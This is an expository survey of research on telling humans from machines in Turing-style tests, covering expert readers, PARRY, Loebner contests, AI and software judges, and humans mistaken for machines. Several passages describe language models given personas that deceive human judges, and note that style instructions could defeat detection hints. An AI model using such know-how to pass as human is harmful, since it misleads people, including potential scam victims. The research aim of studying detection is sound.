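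A bigger problem is that the psychology students and Prolific workers who took part surely included few, if any, people who build or study language models. The survey question therefore mostly compares people who know little with people who know slightly more, or think they do. Even if these groups were equally accurate, that wouldn't tell us how well a specialist would do after years of looking for models' weaknesses. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out. Other studies that rely on self-reports have the same limits, including *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which compares judges by how often they use language models.

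### Five people who write with language models

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, found much larger differences between people. They hired native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half of the articles came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A language model had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

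Four of the first five readers either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of the machine's articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI, with an average confidence of 4 out of 5. The fifth reader, who edited machine-written text every day, made almost no mistakes. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to the fifth reader, and all of them did well on the same articles. The five experts together correctly labelled 93% of the machine's articles and mislabelled 3% of the human ones as AI. Their d′ was about 3.3, compared with 0.1 for the four non-experts. Nobody had trained the experts or told them which answers were right.

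The experts went on to judge four more sets of 60 articles. The table gives the share of machine-written articles that they recognised.

| Source of the machine's articles | Average of the five experts | Least accurate expert overall | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 79% | 17% | 97% |
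| o1-Pro, with a prompt to sound human | 74% | 0% | 100% |

The experts' majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles, and it never labelled a human-written article as AI-generated. But one expert's accuracy fell sharply when OpenAI released its new reasoning model, o1-Pro, because that expert had relied too much on signs of informality, much as the Finnish judges later relied on colloquial language. Another expert, who looked mainly for words that ChatGPT overuses, did worse on articles by Claude, which overuses different words.

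The experts and the other readers often looked at the same features but interpreted them differently. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also thought that people write more grammatically than machines, but the experts knew that the opposite was true.

Five people are too few to show how common this ability is. Their experience came from jobs such as editing and copywriting, so they may have been unusually careful readers before they used a chatbot. Still, the result suggests why the survey question about chatbot use showed no effect. Asking a chatbot for recipes every day may teach someone much less about its prose than correcting that prose for a living.

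The majority vote makes the experts look more accurate than any one of them would be alone. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. But voting doesn't help judges who share a misconception. Judges were right about GPT-4.5 with its persona in 27% of games, and by the same calculation a panel of five such judges would be right only 13% of the time.

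It is also unclear how much of this skill would carry over to a conversation. In a five-minute game, GPT-4.5 with its persona wrote perhaps 20 words (about four messages of up to five words), compared with several hundred in an article. If 700 words give an expert a d′ of 3.3, the square-root rule gives a d′ of about 0.6 for 20 words, which would mean 65% accuracy in a three-party test. Even that may be too high, because it assumes that the same signs are equally common in chat, and the persona prompt was meant to replace the model's usual style. Familiarity with that style might even hurt, since an editor who knows how ChatGPT normally writes could be more certain that a model writing like a terse teenager is human.

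Unlike Russell and colleagues' readers, a judge in a conversation can ask questions. The obvious next experiment is to have such readers judge a three-party test. An older experiment shows that specialists may achieve little when they can only read.

### Psychiatrists and computer scientists read PARRY

PARRY, a 1971 program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, imitated a patient with paranoia. It searched each message for signs of hostility, such as an insult or a threat, and adjusted three numbers that represented fear, anger and mistrust. It then chose a ready-made reply based on the topic and those numbers.

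In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972), eight psychiatrists interviewed both PARRY and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen American psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right.

Because psychiatrists might not be familiar with computer programs, Colby and Hilf also sent the same pairs of transcripts to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. The two groups together were right 49% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 58%.

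In the pair that Colby and Hilf reproduce, the patient believes the Hell's Angels have taken out a contract on the patient's life, and PARRY's replies are about crooked gambling at a racetrack. It isn't obvious which is the machine. A paranoid patient can also dodge a question or change the subject without seeming less human, so the role hid many of the program's failures to understand.

Neither the judges nor the interviewers had a chance to put PARRY under pressure. The judges only read transcripts, and Colby and Hilf hadn't told the interviewers that one of the patients was a program, because they wanted to avoid irrelevant questions. They admitted that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing and would conduct the interviews themselves, and they expected PARRY to fail such a test. Their experiment therefore shows that two kinds of specialist knowledge were of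 little use for judging short transcripts of friendly interviews, but not how useful either kind would be to a judge who could ask questions.

### Questions that separate people from machines

Three philosophers who judged the final of the 2008 Loebner Prize, at the University of Reading, overestimated their success. They thought that one or two good questions, such as "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?", were usually enough to expose a program, and they came away believing that they had identified their partners correctly. The organisers checked the transcripts and found that the philosophers had been right less than 56% of the time and had mistaken both a machine for a human and a human for a machine.

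This figure isn't directly comparable with accuracy in a standard three-party test, because judges in 2008 could also answer that both partners were human or that both were machines. The philosophers took part in only nine of the 96 tests, too few to show whether they did better or worse than less specialised judges. Elbot, the winning program, deceived three of the contest's 12 judges.

Even so, the philosophers' approach to asking questions was sensible. A question is useful to the extent that people and machines answer it differently. "Are you a computer?" doesn't help the judge if every witness says no. But suppose 90% of people and only 30% of programs answer the handshake question sensibly. A judge who began with even odds should then be 75% sure that a witness who answers sensibly is human, and about 88% sure that one who doesn't is a machine.

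The value of any such question depends on the machine. Current language models handle the handshake question easily, so a judge now learns little from a sensible answer to it. Skilled questioners therefore have to find out what the latest machines still do badly. Jones and Bergen's most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried jailbreaks, but nobody yet knows whether teaching other people to do the same would make them more accurate.

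### Passing as a member of a group

Members of a community may not need special training to ask good questions. The sociologist Harry Collins and others have used the imitation game for about two decades to study what members of a group know that outsiders don't. A member questions a fellow member and an outsider pretending to belong. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, by Segersven and Mannila, gives the example of Scots trying to tell other Scots from English people posing as Scottish.

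Collins calls the ability to talk like a member of a group "interactional expertise". People usually acquire it by spending a long time with the group. Someone who has spent years among physicists, for example, may be able to discuss an experiment fluently without being able to carry it out. A language model is unusual because it has learned how climbers or physicists talk from text alone.

In this line of research, an outsider's success depends partly on the judges. Segersven and Henttonen explain that judges succeed when their ability to find criteria that separate members from outsiders exceeds the imitator's fluency. Such criteria are easier to find in an active community with a shared language. People who have something in common but seldom talk about it may have few of them.

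Segersven and Mannila have turned the method into a classroom game in which members of a group try to tell a colleague from a language model. In one example, a programmer asked both witnesses what they did when they were stuck on a task. The machine gave an orderly series of steps, from checking error messages to asking colleagues. The human said it depended on the problem, and mentioned asking a particular colleague who would know about the topic. The programmer chose correctly, partly because experience had shown that real programming problems are too varied for a single procedure, and partly because the machine's answer read like a list, which takes no programming experience to notice.

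In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) had rock climbers question ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber about anything they liked. ChatGPT-4 was convincing on several subjects and used the jargon well. It was less convincing about the experience of climbing, including fear and the discipline of training.

Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, but a climber's questions about climbing may be an exception because the climber can check the answers. Most judges who ask about being in love will accept a plausible cliché, because people answer in clichés too. A climber who has frozen halfway up a wall might expect certain details and notice when they are missing.

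The climbing study was a pilot with one model, and newer models may describe fear better. It also doesn't show that the judges had to be climbers, since a layperson might have found ChatGPT-4's descriptions of fear unconvincing too. Segersven and Arminen could test this by showing the same answers to people who don't climb. If non-climbers did just as well, that would suggest the judges succeeded because the machine's answers were weak, and that being climbers gave them no special advantage.

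Insider knowledge can also fail to help a judge who has outdated ideas about AI. Segersven and Henttonen conclude this from their Finnish judges, who knew colloquial Finnish well but didn't expect a machine to write it. Colby and Hilf similarly thought the ideal judge would understand both the patient and the program.

### Students and Prolific workers

Membership might also explain the largest difference between two groups of judges in Jones and Bergen's study. LLaMa with its persona won 45% of its games with San Diego undergraduates and 65% with Prolific workers. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about two of every thousand studies. All six machines did worse with the students. Overall, the students were right 61% of the time and the Prolific workers 47%.

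Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from common ground, or shared experiences and assumptions. A student could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus and know what a fellow student would say. Prolific workers had much less in common with one another. The prompts gave the models some of this shared knowledge, including the current psychology course offerings in one study and the participants' pay in the other, but couldn't cover everything a student knows about the campus.

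The results fit this explanation only partly. The groups differed most in games where judges asked about logic and mathematics or current events. If local knowledge were the main cause, they should have differed most on questions that depended on it. The students were also more accurate in games with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared, which looks more like a general advantage.

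The students may have done better simply because they tried harder. They did better even against ELIZA, which judges can recognise without knowing the campus. The difference for ELIZA alone could easily be due to chance, but there was a similar difference for GPT-4o without a persona. The Prolific workers also became less accurate as they played more games, while the students didn't, so boredom may have affected the two groups differently.

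The human witnesses are another possible cause of the students' higher accuracy, because every participant also played that role. The students' average age was 21 and the Prolific workers' was 39, while LLaMa's persona was 19. If the older witnesses wrote more formally, they would have seemed less human than LLaMa to a judge who looked for slang. Students who wrote casually would have been harder for LLaMa to beat. Part of the students' higher accuracy would then come from their fellow students' style rather than their own judgement.

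Experimenters could separate these explanations by having both groups judge both kinds of witness. If students were more accurate with both kinds, they would be better judges in general. If they were more accurate only with other students, common ground would be the more likely reason. If both groups did better when the human witness was a student, the witnesses would explain the gap.

Whatever the students' advantage was, it didn't save them from GPT-4.5 with its persona, which usually beat their fellow students.

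### A paragraph of advice

A short written hint made a larger difference in an experiment with virtual patients, programs that medical students can interview for practice. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) began with transcripts of medical students interviewing doctors playing patients. They put the same questions to GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with the same symptoms and history. Fifty psychology undergraduates then read ten human and ten machine dialogues and said which were which. Everyone had a short tutorial, and half also received a hint.

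These students read a hint that computer-generated responses tend to be more formal and structured, avoid fillers such as "um" and repeat fewer words, and that they might be a bit longer and more detailed. The published counts cover 24 students with the hint and 23 without it.

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues judged human | 179 of 230 (78%) | 203 of 240 (85%) |
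| Machine dialogues judged human | 156 of 230 (68%) | 116 of 240 (48%) |
| Accuracy | 55% | 68% |
| d′ | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.49 |

The difference in accuracy was significant (p = 0.004). The last two rows, calculated from the counts, show that the hint more than tripled the students' sensitivity but barely changed their strong tendency to answer "human". Unlike the tips in the deepfake study, the hint helped students recognise more machines without making them mistake more humans for machines. In a three-party test, the change in d′ would raise accuracy from about 58% to 77%.

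The hint probably worked because most of it was true of this particular machine. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues had based it partly on an analysis of 1,045 conversation turns. They later confirmed that GPT-4o used fewer interjections and a more varied vocabulary than the human patients. The advice about length was less accurate. The machine wrote about 9% fewer words overall, though it tended to say more when the human's answer was brief.

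Specific advice of this kind worked, although feedback had failed in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Readers who get only feedback have to work out which features matter, and a short session may not give them enough examples to do so.

Still, this is weak evidence that a hint would help in a conversation, because the students read finished dialogues and asked no questions. Some of the difference in style may also come from comparing transcribed speech, which includes hesitations, with machine-written text. GPT-4o was instructed to use conversational language, but not specifically to add fillers or repeat words. A developer who had read the hint could easily add that instruction, and the hint would then mislead anyone who relied on it.

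Jones and Bergen's judges might have benefited from a warning that slang and missing punctuation don't prove that a writer is human. Such a warning would be hard for a machine to exploit, because it removes a bad cue without adding a new one to imitate. An experiment could give some judges this warning and others a list of positive signs, then test both groups on a machine they hadn't seen before. Only a test on an unfamiliar machine would show whether they had learned anything that applies beyond one model.

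### Laypeople or experts?

People who choose lay judges usually cite Turing's 1952 remark that the jurors should not be experts about machines. His 1950 phrase "average interrogator" is less clear. People usually take it to mean a non-expert judge, but Kabbach points out that it can also refer to the average result of many judges. The two readings are compatible, but under the second alone, a representative sample of judges could include a few experts.

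A better reason to use laypeople as judges is to study everyday deception. Someone who runs a romance scam with a chatbot only has to fool the victims, who won't have an AI researcher to help them. A test of how often such a scam would succeed should therefore use judges who resemble its likely victims. Even then, an imitation test makes detection easier than in real life, because it warns the judge that one of the witnesses may be a machine.

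Experts are the better choice for testing whether any difference exists between the machine and a person. When lay judges do no better than chance, the machine may be indistinguishable from a person, or the judges may have missed the difference. A single judge who is reliably right shows that there is a difference, at least for that format and machine. A judge who was guessing would get 18 or more out of 20 games right only about once in 5,000 attempts.

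An experimenter who looks for an unusually accurate judge in a large group has to allow for luck. If 100 people guess their way through 20 games each, the best of them will probably get 15 or 16 right. The highest scorers should therefore play again with new witnesses. The five experts in Russell and colleagues' study passed a similar check by staying accurate as a group over four further sets of articles.

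An expert panel also makes a pass more informative. Judges who know the community, read machine-written text for a living and have practised on recent models would be much harder to fool than undergraduates. If they too did no better than chance after an hour, it would be hard to blame carelessness or ignorance. But a machine that failed against them might still deceive nearly everyone else, so experimenters should report results for experts and laypeople separately.

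Turing excluded experts, probably because he thought they would be prejudiced against machines. That reason is weaker in a three-party test, where even a prejudiced expert has to work out which witness is the machine.

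## Is the difference missing from the text, or does the judge miss it?

A judge can fail to identify the machine because its messages are too much like a person's to contain any evidence of their source, or because the judge overlooks or misreads the evidence. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Qiwei Zhao, Cristina Becchio and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Both can produce a win rate of 50%, but a better judge could do better with the same text only if the failure was one of readout.

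### Separating encoding from readout

Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, in which people read short stories about lies, irony or misunderstandings and explain a character's behaviour in their own words. They collected answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and kept only those that earned full marks, so judges couldn't tell them apart by looking for bad reasoning. This gave them 119 pairs of human and GPT-4 answers and 120 pairs of human and GPT-5 answers.

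The judges were 3,824 Prolific workers, who each read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the human's answer, and the other half had to pick the AI's. All then rated their confidence and explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, each on the pairs that contained its own answers.

The researchers measured encoding by training a simple classifier to identify the human's answer from 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation, redundancy and level of detail. They took these features from the cues that judges mentioned in their explanations, so a careful reader could notice all of them. They measured readout by fitting the same kind of model to the judges' choices, which showed how much weight judges gave each feature and whether they took it as a sign of a human or a machine.

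| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| Human judges' d′, asked to find the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| Human judges' d′, asked to find the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| AI judge's d′, asked to find the AI | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| AI judge's d′, asked to find the human | −1.11 | 2.01 |

These d′ values come from choices between two answers, so they are about 1.4 times as high as d′ values from judging one witness at a time. They are averages over pairs with only four verdicts in each order. Because the researchers corrected perfect scores, a judge who never made a mistake would get only 2.56. Allowing for this, human judges were right about GPT-5's answers roughly 65% of the time when they looked for the AI and 55% when they looked for the human. As a judge, GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time.

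Most of the human judges' errors with GPT-5 therefore came from missing evidence that was in the text. The classifier detected that evidence, and GPT-5 itself found most of it without any labelled examples. The evidence was a little weaker than with GPT-4, whose answers were longer and more repetitive than people's. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's and differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typos. Human judges made little use of those two cues and kept treating length as a sign of AI.

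As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. This helped it find the AI but put its accuracy well below chance when it was looking for the human.

The judges' explanations only partly matched how they made their choices. Zhao and colleagues scored how well the cues each group reported matched the cues that predicted its choices, from −1 (every cue reversed) to 1 (a perfect match). Human judges of GPT-4's answers scored a little over 0.6. GPT-5 scored 0.30, partly because it listed greater detail as a sign of AI but tended to pick more detailed answers as human. When experimenters sort verdicts by the reasons judges give, as Jones and Bergen and the Finnish researchers did, some of those reasons are likely to be wrong.

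### "Which is the human?" or "Which is the AI?"

Each pair had one human answer and one AI answer, so finding the human and finding the AI were logically the same task. Yet human judges were clearly better at finding the AI, especially with GPT-5's answers, and their choices followed the informative features more closely when they were looking for the AI. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of how a machine writes than of how a person does.

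A difference of this size could decide whether a machine passes. Suppose judges do just as well in a three-party test of 100 games. If asked to find the human, they would mistake the machine for the human in about 45 games, which is not significantly different from chance. If asked to find the AI, they would make that mistake in about 35 games, which is significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to pick the human, which on this evidence makes the test easier for the machine to pass.

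The effect might be larger or smaller in conversation, where a judge who is trying to spot a machine may also ask different questions. Until someone tests this, experimenters could assign the two wordings at random and report the results separately. They should at least use the same wording when comparing machines.

Wording also affected whether experience with chatbots helped. Participants who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding GPT-5's answer than those who used them less, and they relied on punctuation and typos rather than length. They had no advantage when the task was to find the human's answer, or in either task with GPT-4's answers. This may be another reason chatbot use didn't predict accuracy in Jones and Bergen's studies. In *Human or Machine?*, where judges heard recorded conversations and said whether one speaker was human or machine, those most familiar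 with AI were right 79% of the time and those least familiar 64%. In both comparisons, though, the more experienced judges may have differed from the others in age or other ways.

### Reading instead of asking

The judges who read the story answers couldn't ask questions. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, argues that reading a finished text is therefore a different experiment from Turing's, because an interrogator can choose questions that make people and machines behave differently. In theory, the best strategy for choosing each question based on earlier answers does at least as well as the best fixed list of questions, but experimenters have to measure whether real judges benefit.

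In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 public test to 109 students. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original judges in the same conversations. Live questioning may explain much of this gap, but the original judges had come through social media, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

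A later study by the same team, *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), removed that problem by drawing live judges and readers from one student population and running the two studies in alternating halves. The live judges played 616 two-party games of up to five minutes, and 50 other students read 50 transcripts each. Live judges were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.39). A live advantage of about ten percentage points is still within the margin of error.

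Questioning may still matter more than this comparison suggests. The readers saw answers to questions that somebody else had chosen to expose a machine, so they lacked only the choice of questions and the timing of the replies. If most judges don't know what to ask, choosing the questions would help them little.

Readers from the same population also shared the live judges' ideas about people and machines. They agreed with the original verdict 68% of the time, compared with 55% in the 2024 study. They called real people human in 73% of conversations, and GPT-4o in 84% when it was prompted to write informally and make mistakes.

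### AI models as judges

In 1996 the psychologist Stuart Watt proposed using a machine as the judge. He wanted to know whether it would attribute minds to others as people do, so a machine does well in his "inverted" test if it makes the same mistakes as human judges. Recent experimenters have mostly asked the more practical question of whether a machine judge can correctly tell humans from machines.

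Early results were poor, with GPT-4 judging only 36.4% of the 2024 transcripts correctly. A score this far below chance is evidence that the text contained a difference and GPT-4 misread it, since reversing all its verdicts would have made 63.6% of them correct, almost matching the live judges.

GPT-4o's failure in the 2025 study had a different cause. Its accuracy was 49%, and Rathi and colleagues concluded that it was significantly worse than human judges and less sensitive to the difference between people and machines. But a judge can be less accurate without being less sensitive. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

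| Judge | People judged human | Machines judged human | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live students | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| Students reading | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o reading | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 | −1.04 |

GPT-4o separated people from machines about as well as the students who read the same transcripts. It was less accurate because it was heavily biased towards answering "human" in a test where 64% of the witnesses were machines. If each judge had compared two witnesses at a time, expected accuracy would have been about 70% for GPT-4o and 69% for the students. These estimates assume that impressions of people and machines are equally spread out, and they depend on that assumption more than usual because GPT-4o and the students had such different cut-offs for answering "human".

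Models still tended to call their partners human when they could ask questions. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven models from about the first half of 2025 each asked a hidden partner up to ten questions. They called 123 of 140 people human, but also 95 of 98 machines. They caught three machines with minimal instructions and none with a detailed persona.

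An AI judge may also have information about a text's authorship that it doesn't use in its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates what models represent about authorship from the answers they give, and reports that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes how models use that information to answer. Specialised training can help. In *Human or Machine?*, ordinary AI models correctly classified an average of 45% of the recorded conversations, human judges 73%, and a model trained on 1,056 similar recordings 96%. Some of the human conversations came from older collections, so the trained model could have used differences in recording conditions, but it also did well on three new sets of recordings, including noisy telephone calls.

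### Inverse Turing Bench

Asking judges to choose which of two witnesses is human removes their bias towards answering "human". Hager and colleagues gave AI judges this choice, using 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The human results below are the original judges' live verdicts on the same games.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
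|---|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |

The persona that misled the human judges removed most of the AI judges' advantage too. Opus and GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than chance against it. Extra reasoning barely changed Opus's score, which was 77.6% without it and 77.9% with the maximum amount.

The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial program that scores how likely a text is to have come from an AI. It chose correctly in 89% of pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages, and the persona hardly affected its accuracy. In ELIZA's games, however, it was right 59% of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 were always right. Against the language models alone, GPTZero was right about nine times in ten.

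This largely answers the question for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with their persona. Their messages differed from people's in ways that GPTZero could detect, but the human judges missed or misread the difference. GPTZero could not have used reply timing, and it did not help choose the questions.

Hager and colleagues note that the best AI judges were released after the AI witnesses and may have been trained on text those witnesses wrote. The transcripts also contain only one persona, and a detector might do worse against a character with other habits. When the researchers trained a small language model on the transcripts, it correctly picked the human in 78% of pairs it hadn't seen. A classifier that used only word frequencies was right 47% of the time, so the difference wasn't only in vocabulary.

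GPTZero's results also show the effect of format. Its accuracy was 77% when it had to label each witness separately. Under the signal detection formulas, an unbiased judge with that accuracy would score 86% with two witnesses, close to the 89% GPTZero achieved.

### From story answers to conversation

The central finding about story answers also holds for chat in the benchmark. In both cases, people overlooked differences that software could detect. GPT-5's success as a judge holds only in part, because Zhao and colleagues never told the models that wrote the answers to imitate a person. The fair comparison is with the machines that had no persona, which Opus and GPT-5.5 also identified more than 90% of the time. The informative features in GPT-5's answers were punctuation and typos, which a persona prompt can change.

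Chat messages also give a detector less text. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three detectors that need no training on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of human passages as machine-written. The best detector, Binoculars, flagged 10.5% of machine passages at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. These rates imply that d′ was 4.8 times as high at 200 tokens as at 10, close to the 4.5 expected from the square-root rule. Given one human and one machine passage, Binoculars would correctly tell which was which roughly 61% of the time at 10 tokens, 73% at 50 and 91% at 200.

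GPTZero did much better than that on witnesses who often wrote only a few dozen words, so short text doesn't rule out detection. But DetectGPT, another detector, scored 46% on the same transcripts. Someone who had tried only DetectGPT might have concluded that the transcripts contained no difference.

Results for short social media replies are similar. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine freely available models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. When the models had only a description of the user, a trained classifier told their replies from human ones at least 85% of the time. Ten examples of the user's own replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and relevant earlier posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. The description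 itself made almost no difference. Jones and Bergen's persona had a large effect on human judges, but it included detailed rules of style, and fooling a person is a different task from fooling a classifier. The models Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tested were mostly small, so replies from the strongest systems might be harder to detect.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

The weakest claim is that a machine is indistinguishable to the judges who took part. A win rate supports this directly, but only for those judges and the question they had to answer. With GPT-5's story answers, results differed even between the questions "Which is the human?" and "Which is the AI?"

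Some human judges can probably distinguish long machine-written texts from human ones, since expert readers have recognised machine-written articles. Nobody knows yet whether any judge could reliably tell a machine from a person in conversation.

The strongest claim is that no detector of any kind could do better than chance. Schnell gives its exact meaning. If human and machine sources are equally likely, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

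½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce every possible text equally often and 1 if they have no text in common. The overlap between the sources is 1 − TV, and no improvement in the detector can reduce the error below half of it. The classifier's 7.5% error on GPT-5's answers therefore limits the overlap to about 15%, give or take sampling error. (The "sources" here are pairs with the human's answer first and pairs with the AI's first.) Human judges who were right 55% of the time did only as well as a perfect judge would if the overlap were 90%.

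The strongest claim is that no detector can tell the machine's text from human text. One successful detector would refute it, and failed detectors can't prove it because the next one might succeed. The claim also has to specify which people the machine is compared with and what kind of evidence is used. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, and a machine that matches students in a transcript may not match lawyers, or pass when the judge can ask another question.

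One powerful detector also cannot substitute for all of them. GPTZero was right in 36 of 61 games against ELIZA (59%), which is not significantly better than guessing. If GPTZero were the only judge, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would count as indistinguishable from a person.

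## When real people are judged to be machines

Judges who look for signs of a machine sometimes mistake a person for one. In the main two-party text tests, they judged 27% to 34% of human witnesses to be machines, including a third of those in the 2024 test of GPT-4. This error is called the confederate effect because the organisers of the Loebner Prize called their human witnesses "confederates".

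### The early contests

At the first Loebner contest, in Boston in 1991, each witness had a single topic. Cynthia Clay, a writer who had answered a newspaper advertisement for people who could type, knew an enormous amount about Shakespeare, so the organisers made her a witness on that subject. Shieber (1994), who was a referee in the witnesses' room, reported in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that three of the ten judges took her for a program. One of them reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Discover (1992) also reported three such verdicts, but Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, and The Computer Museum, which hosted the contest, reported two.

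On average, the judges still ranked Clay and the other human witness above all six programs. She told Seibel that she hadn't worried about whether people would think she was human, and had mainly wanted to talk about Shakespeare for three hours. Nearly every judge asked about her favourite play, and she named a different one each time to amuse herself. She also pointed out the "snaky" s sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches. Most of the programs relied on ELIZA's old tricks, such as repeating the judge's own words, so a judge who knew those tricks would have taken her remark as strong evidence that she was human.

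In the 2003 contest at the University of Surrey, two judges gave each of the human witnesses, a man and a woman, the lowest possible score, which meant "definitely a machine". One judge gave it to both. Huma Shah explains in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) that judges in practical tests up to 2003 interviewed one witness at a time, so a suspicious judge could judge every witness to be a machine. In 2005, Shah and Henry named the mistaking of humans for machines the confederate effect.

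### Three conversations at Bletchley Park

On 23 June 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, Shah, Kevin Warwick and their colleagues ran 180 five-minute tests at Bletchley Park with 30 judges, 25 human witnesses and five programs. Each human witness met six judges. In *Intelligent Agents*, Warwick and Shah reproduce several conversations in which the judge mistook a person for a machine.

One witness revealed almost no personal information. When the judge asked for a name, the witness replied, "I do not have a name." When asked about school or work, the witness said, "I don't recall doing any of those." The witness also claimed never to have been to Bletchley Park, perhaps thinking that the judge meant before that day. Warwick and Shah consider the judge's verdict of "machine" defensible. The organisers may have contributed to it by telling human witnesses to be themselves but also to protect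 their identity. Anyone who took the second instruction literally would have to dodge the questions strangers usually ask, and the programs of the time also dodged questions.

Another witness was Warwick himself. When he asked how the judge was, the judge answered "I'm good", and Warwick asked whether that was a name, "like in the Good Life?" He was referring to a British television comedy about a couple called Tom and Barbara Good. The judge apparently didn't know it, and asked whether Tom and Barbara were the witness's names. Warwick's question was a pun, but to someone who doesn't know the series it looks like the mistake of a program that has searched "I'm good" for a name. The judge was certain that Warwick was a machine. None of his other five judges classified him as human either, so the joke can't be the whole explanation.

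In a third conversation, the judge began with the single word "pastasciutta", an Italian term for pasta, apparently expecting any person to recognise "pasta" in it, but the witness didn't. The judge asked if anything in the word was familiar, and the witness replied that it had no "sexual aspect". Warwick and Shah explain that "familiar" has a sexual sense, which the judge seems not to have known. The witness then complained of boredom and, when asked about time zones, said that the whole world should have one time. The verdict was again "definitely a machine", though the witness's refusal to cooperate may have mattered as much as the misunderstandings.

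These explanations are guesses based on conversations that Warwick and Shah selected because the judges had been wrong. Other witnesses behaved in similar ways, but their judges correctly recognised them as people. One answered a string of questions with "nopes" and "no idea", and another claimed to be the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. To learn whether evasion or brevity causes the confederate effect, researchers would have to score all the conversations for these habits without knowing the verdicts.

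### An international student in Reading

A witness using a second language may make mistakes that resemble a program's. In *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*, Shah and Warwick reproduce a conversation from the 2008 Loebner final, at the University of Reading, in which a judge asked an international student about his favourite film. The student asked the same question back. The judge then asked whether he liked it "hear in Reading", misspelling "here", and the student wondered what science fiction the judge meant "in reading". They had just been discussing science fiction and the town's name looks like an ordinary word, so the mistake was understandable, but a program that responded to keywords could easily have made it too. The judge called the student a machine and noted that he had "missed some questions".

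His language alone doesn't explain the verdict, because the judge called the other witness human even though she was also a non-native speaker of English and twice answered "it depends". This was a control game, in which both witnesses were people, but the organisers hadn't explicitly told judges that such pairs existed. A judge who had decided that one witness was human therefore had reason to assume that the other was a machine.

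### Human voices

Judges also mistake people for machines when they can hear them speak. *Human or Machine?* recorded 28 volunteers from ten countries and regions, many of them talking to nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the human conversations came from existing collections, and others were recorded with the same opening lines as the machine conversations. In a third set, speech software performed both parts of a script. In an online game, 397 players made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker in a recording was human or machine. They earned points for accuracy and appeared on a public leaderboard.

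Players judged the human speakers to be human 86.7% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but the English figure seems to rest on very few verdicts. The rate for both languages together was 70.3%, which is possible only if about 2% of the verdicts on human speakers concerned English recordings. That would be perhaps 15 verdicts, and 13 out of 15 is 86.7%. The 95% confidence interval for such a small sample runs from 62% to 96%, so the true English rate could be lower than the Chinese one.

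The way the researchers prepared the recordings may also have made people harder to recognise as human. They discarded many human conversations with interruptions, because many voice systems couldn't yet interrupt naturally, and chose conversations in which both people spoke about equally often. They also evened out the pauses. These steps made the comparison fairer to the machines but removed habits that might have shown that a speaker was human.

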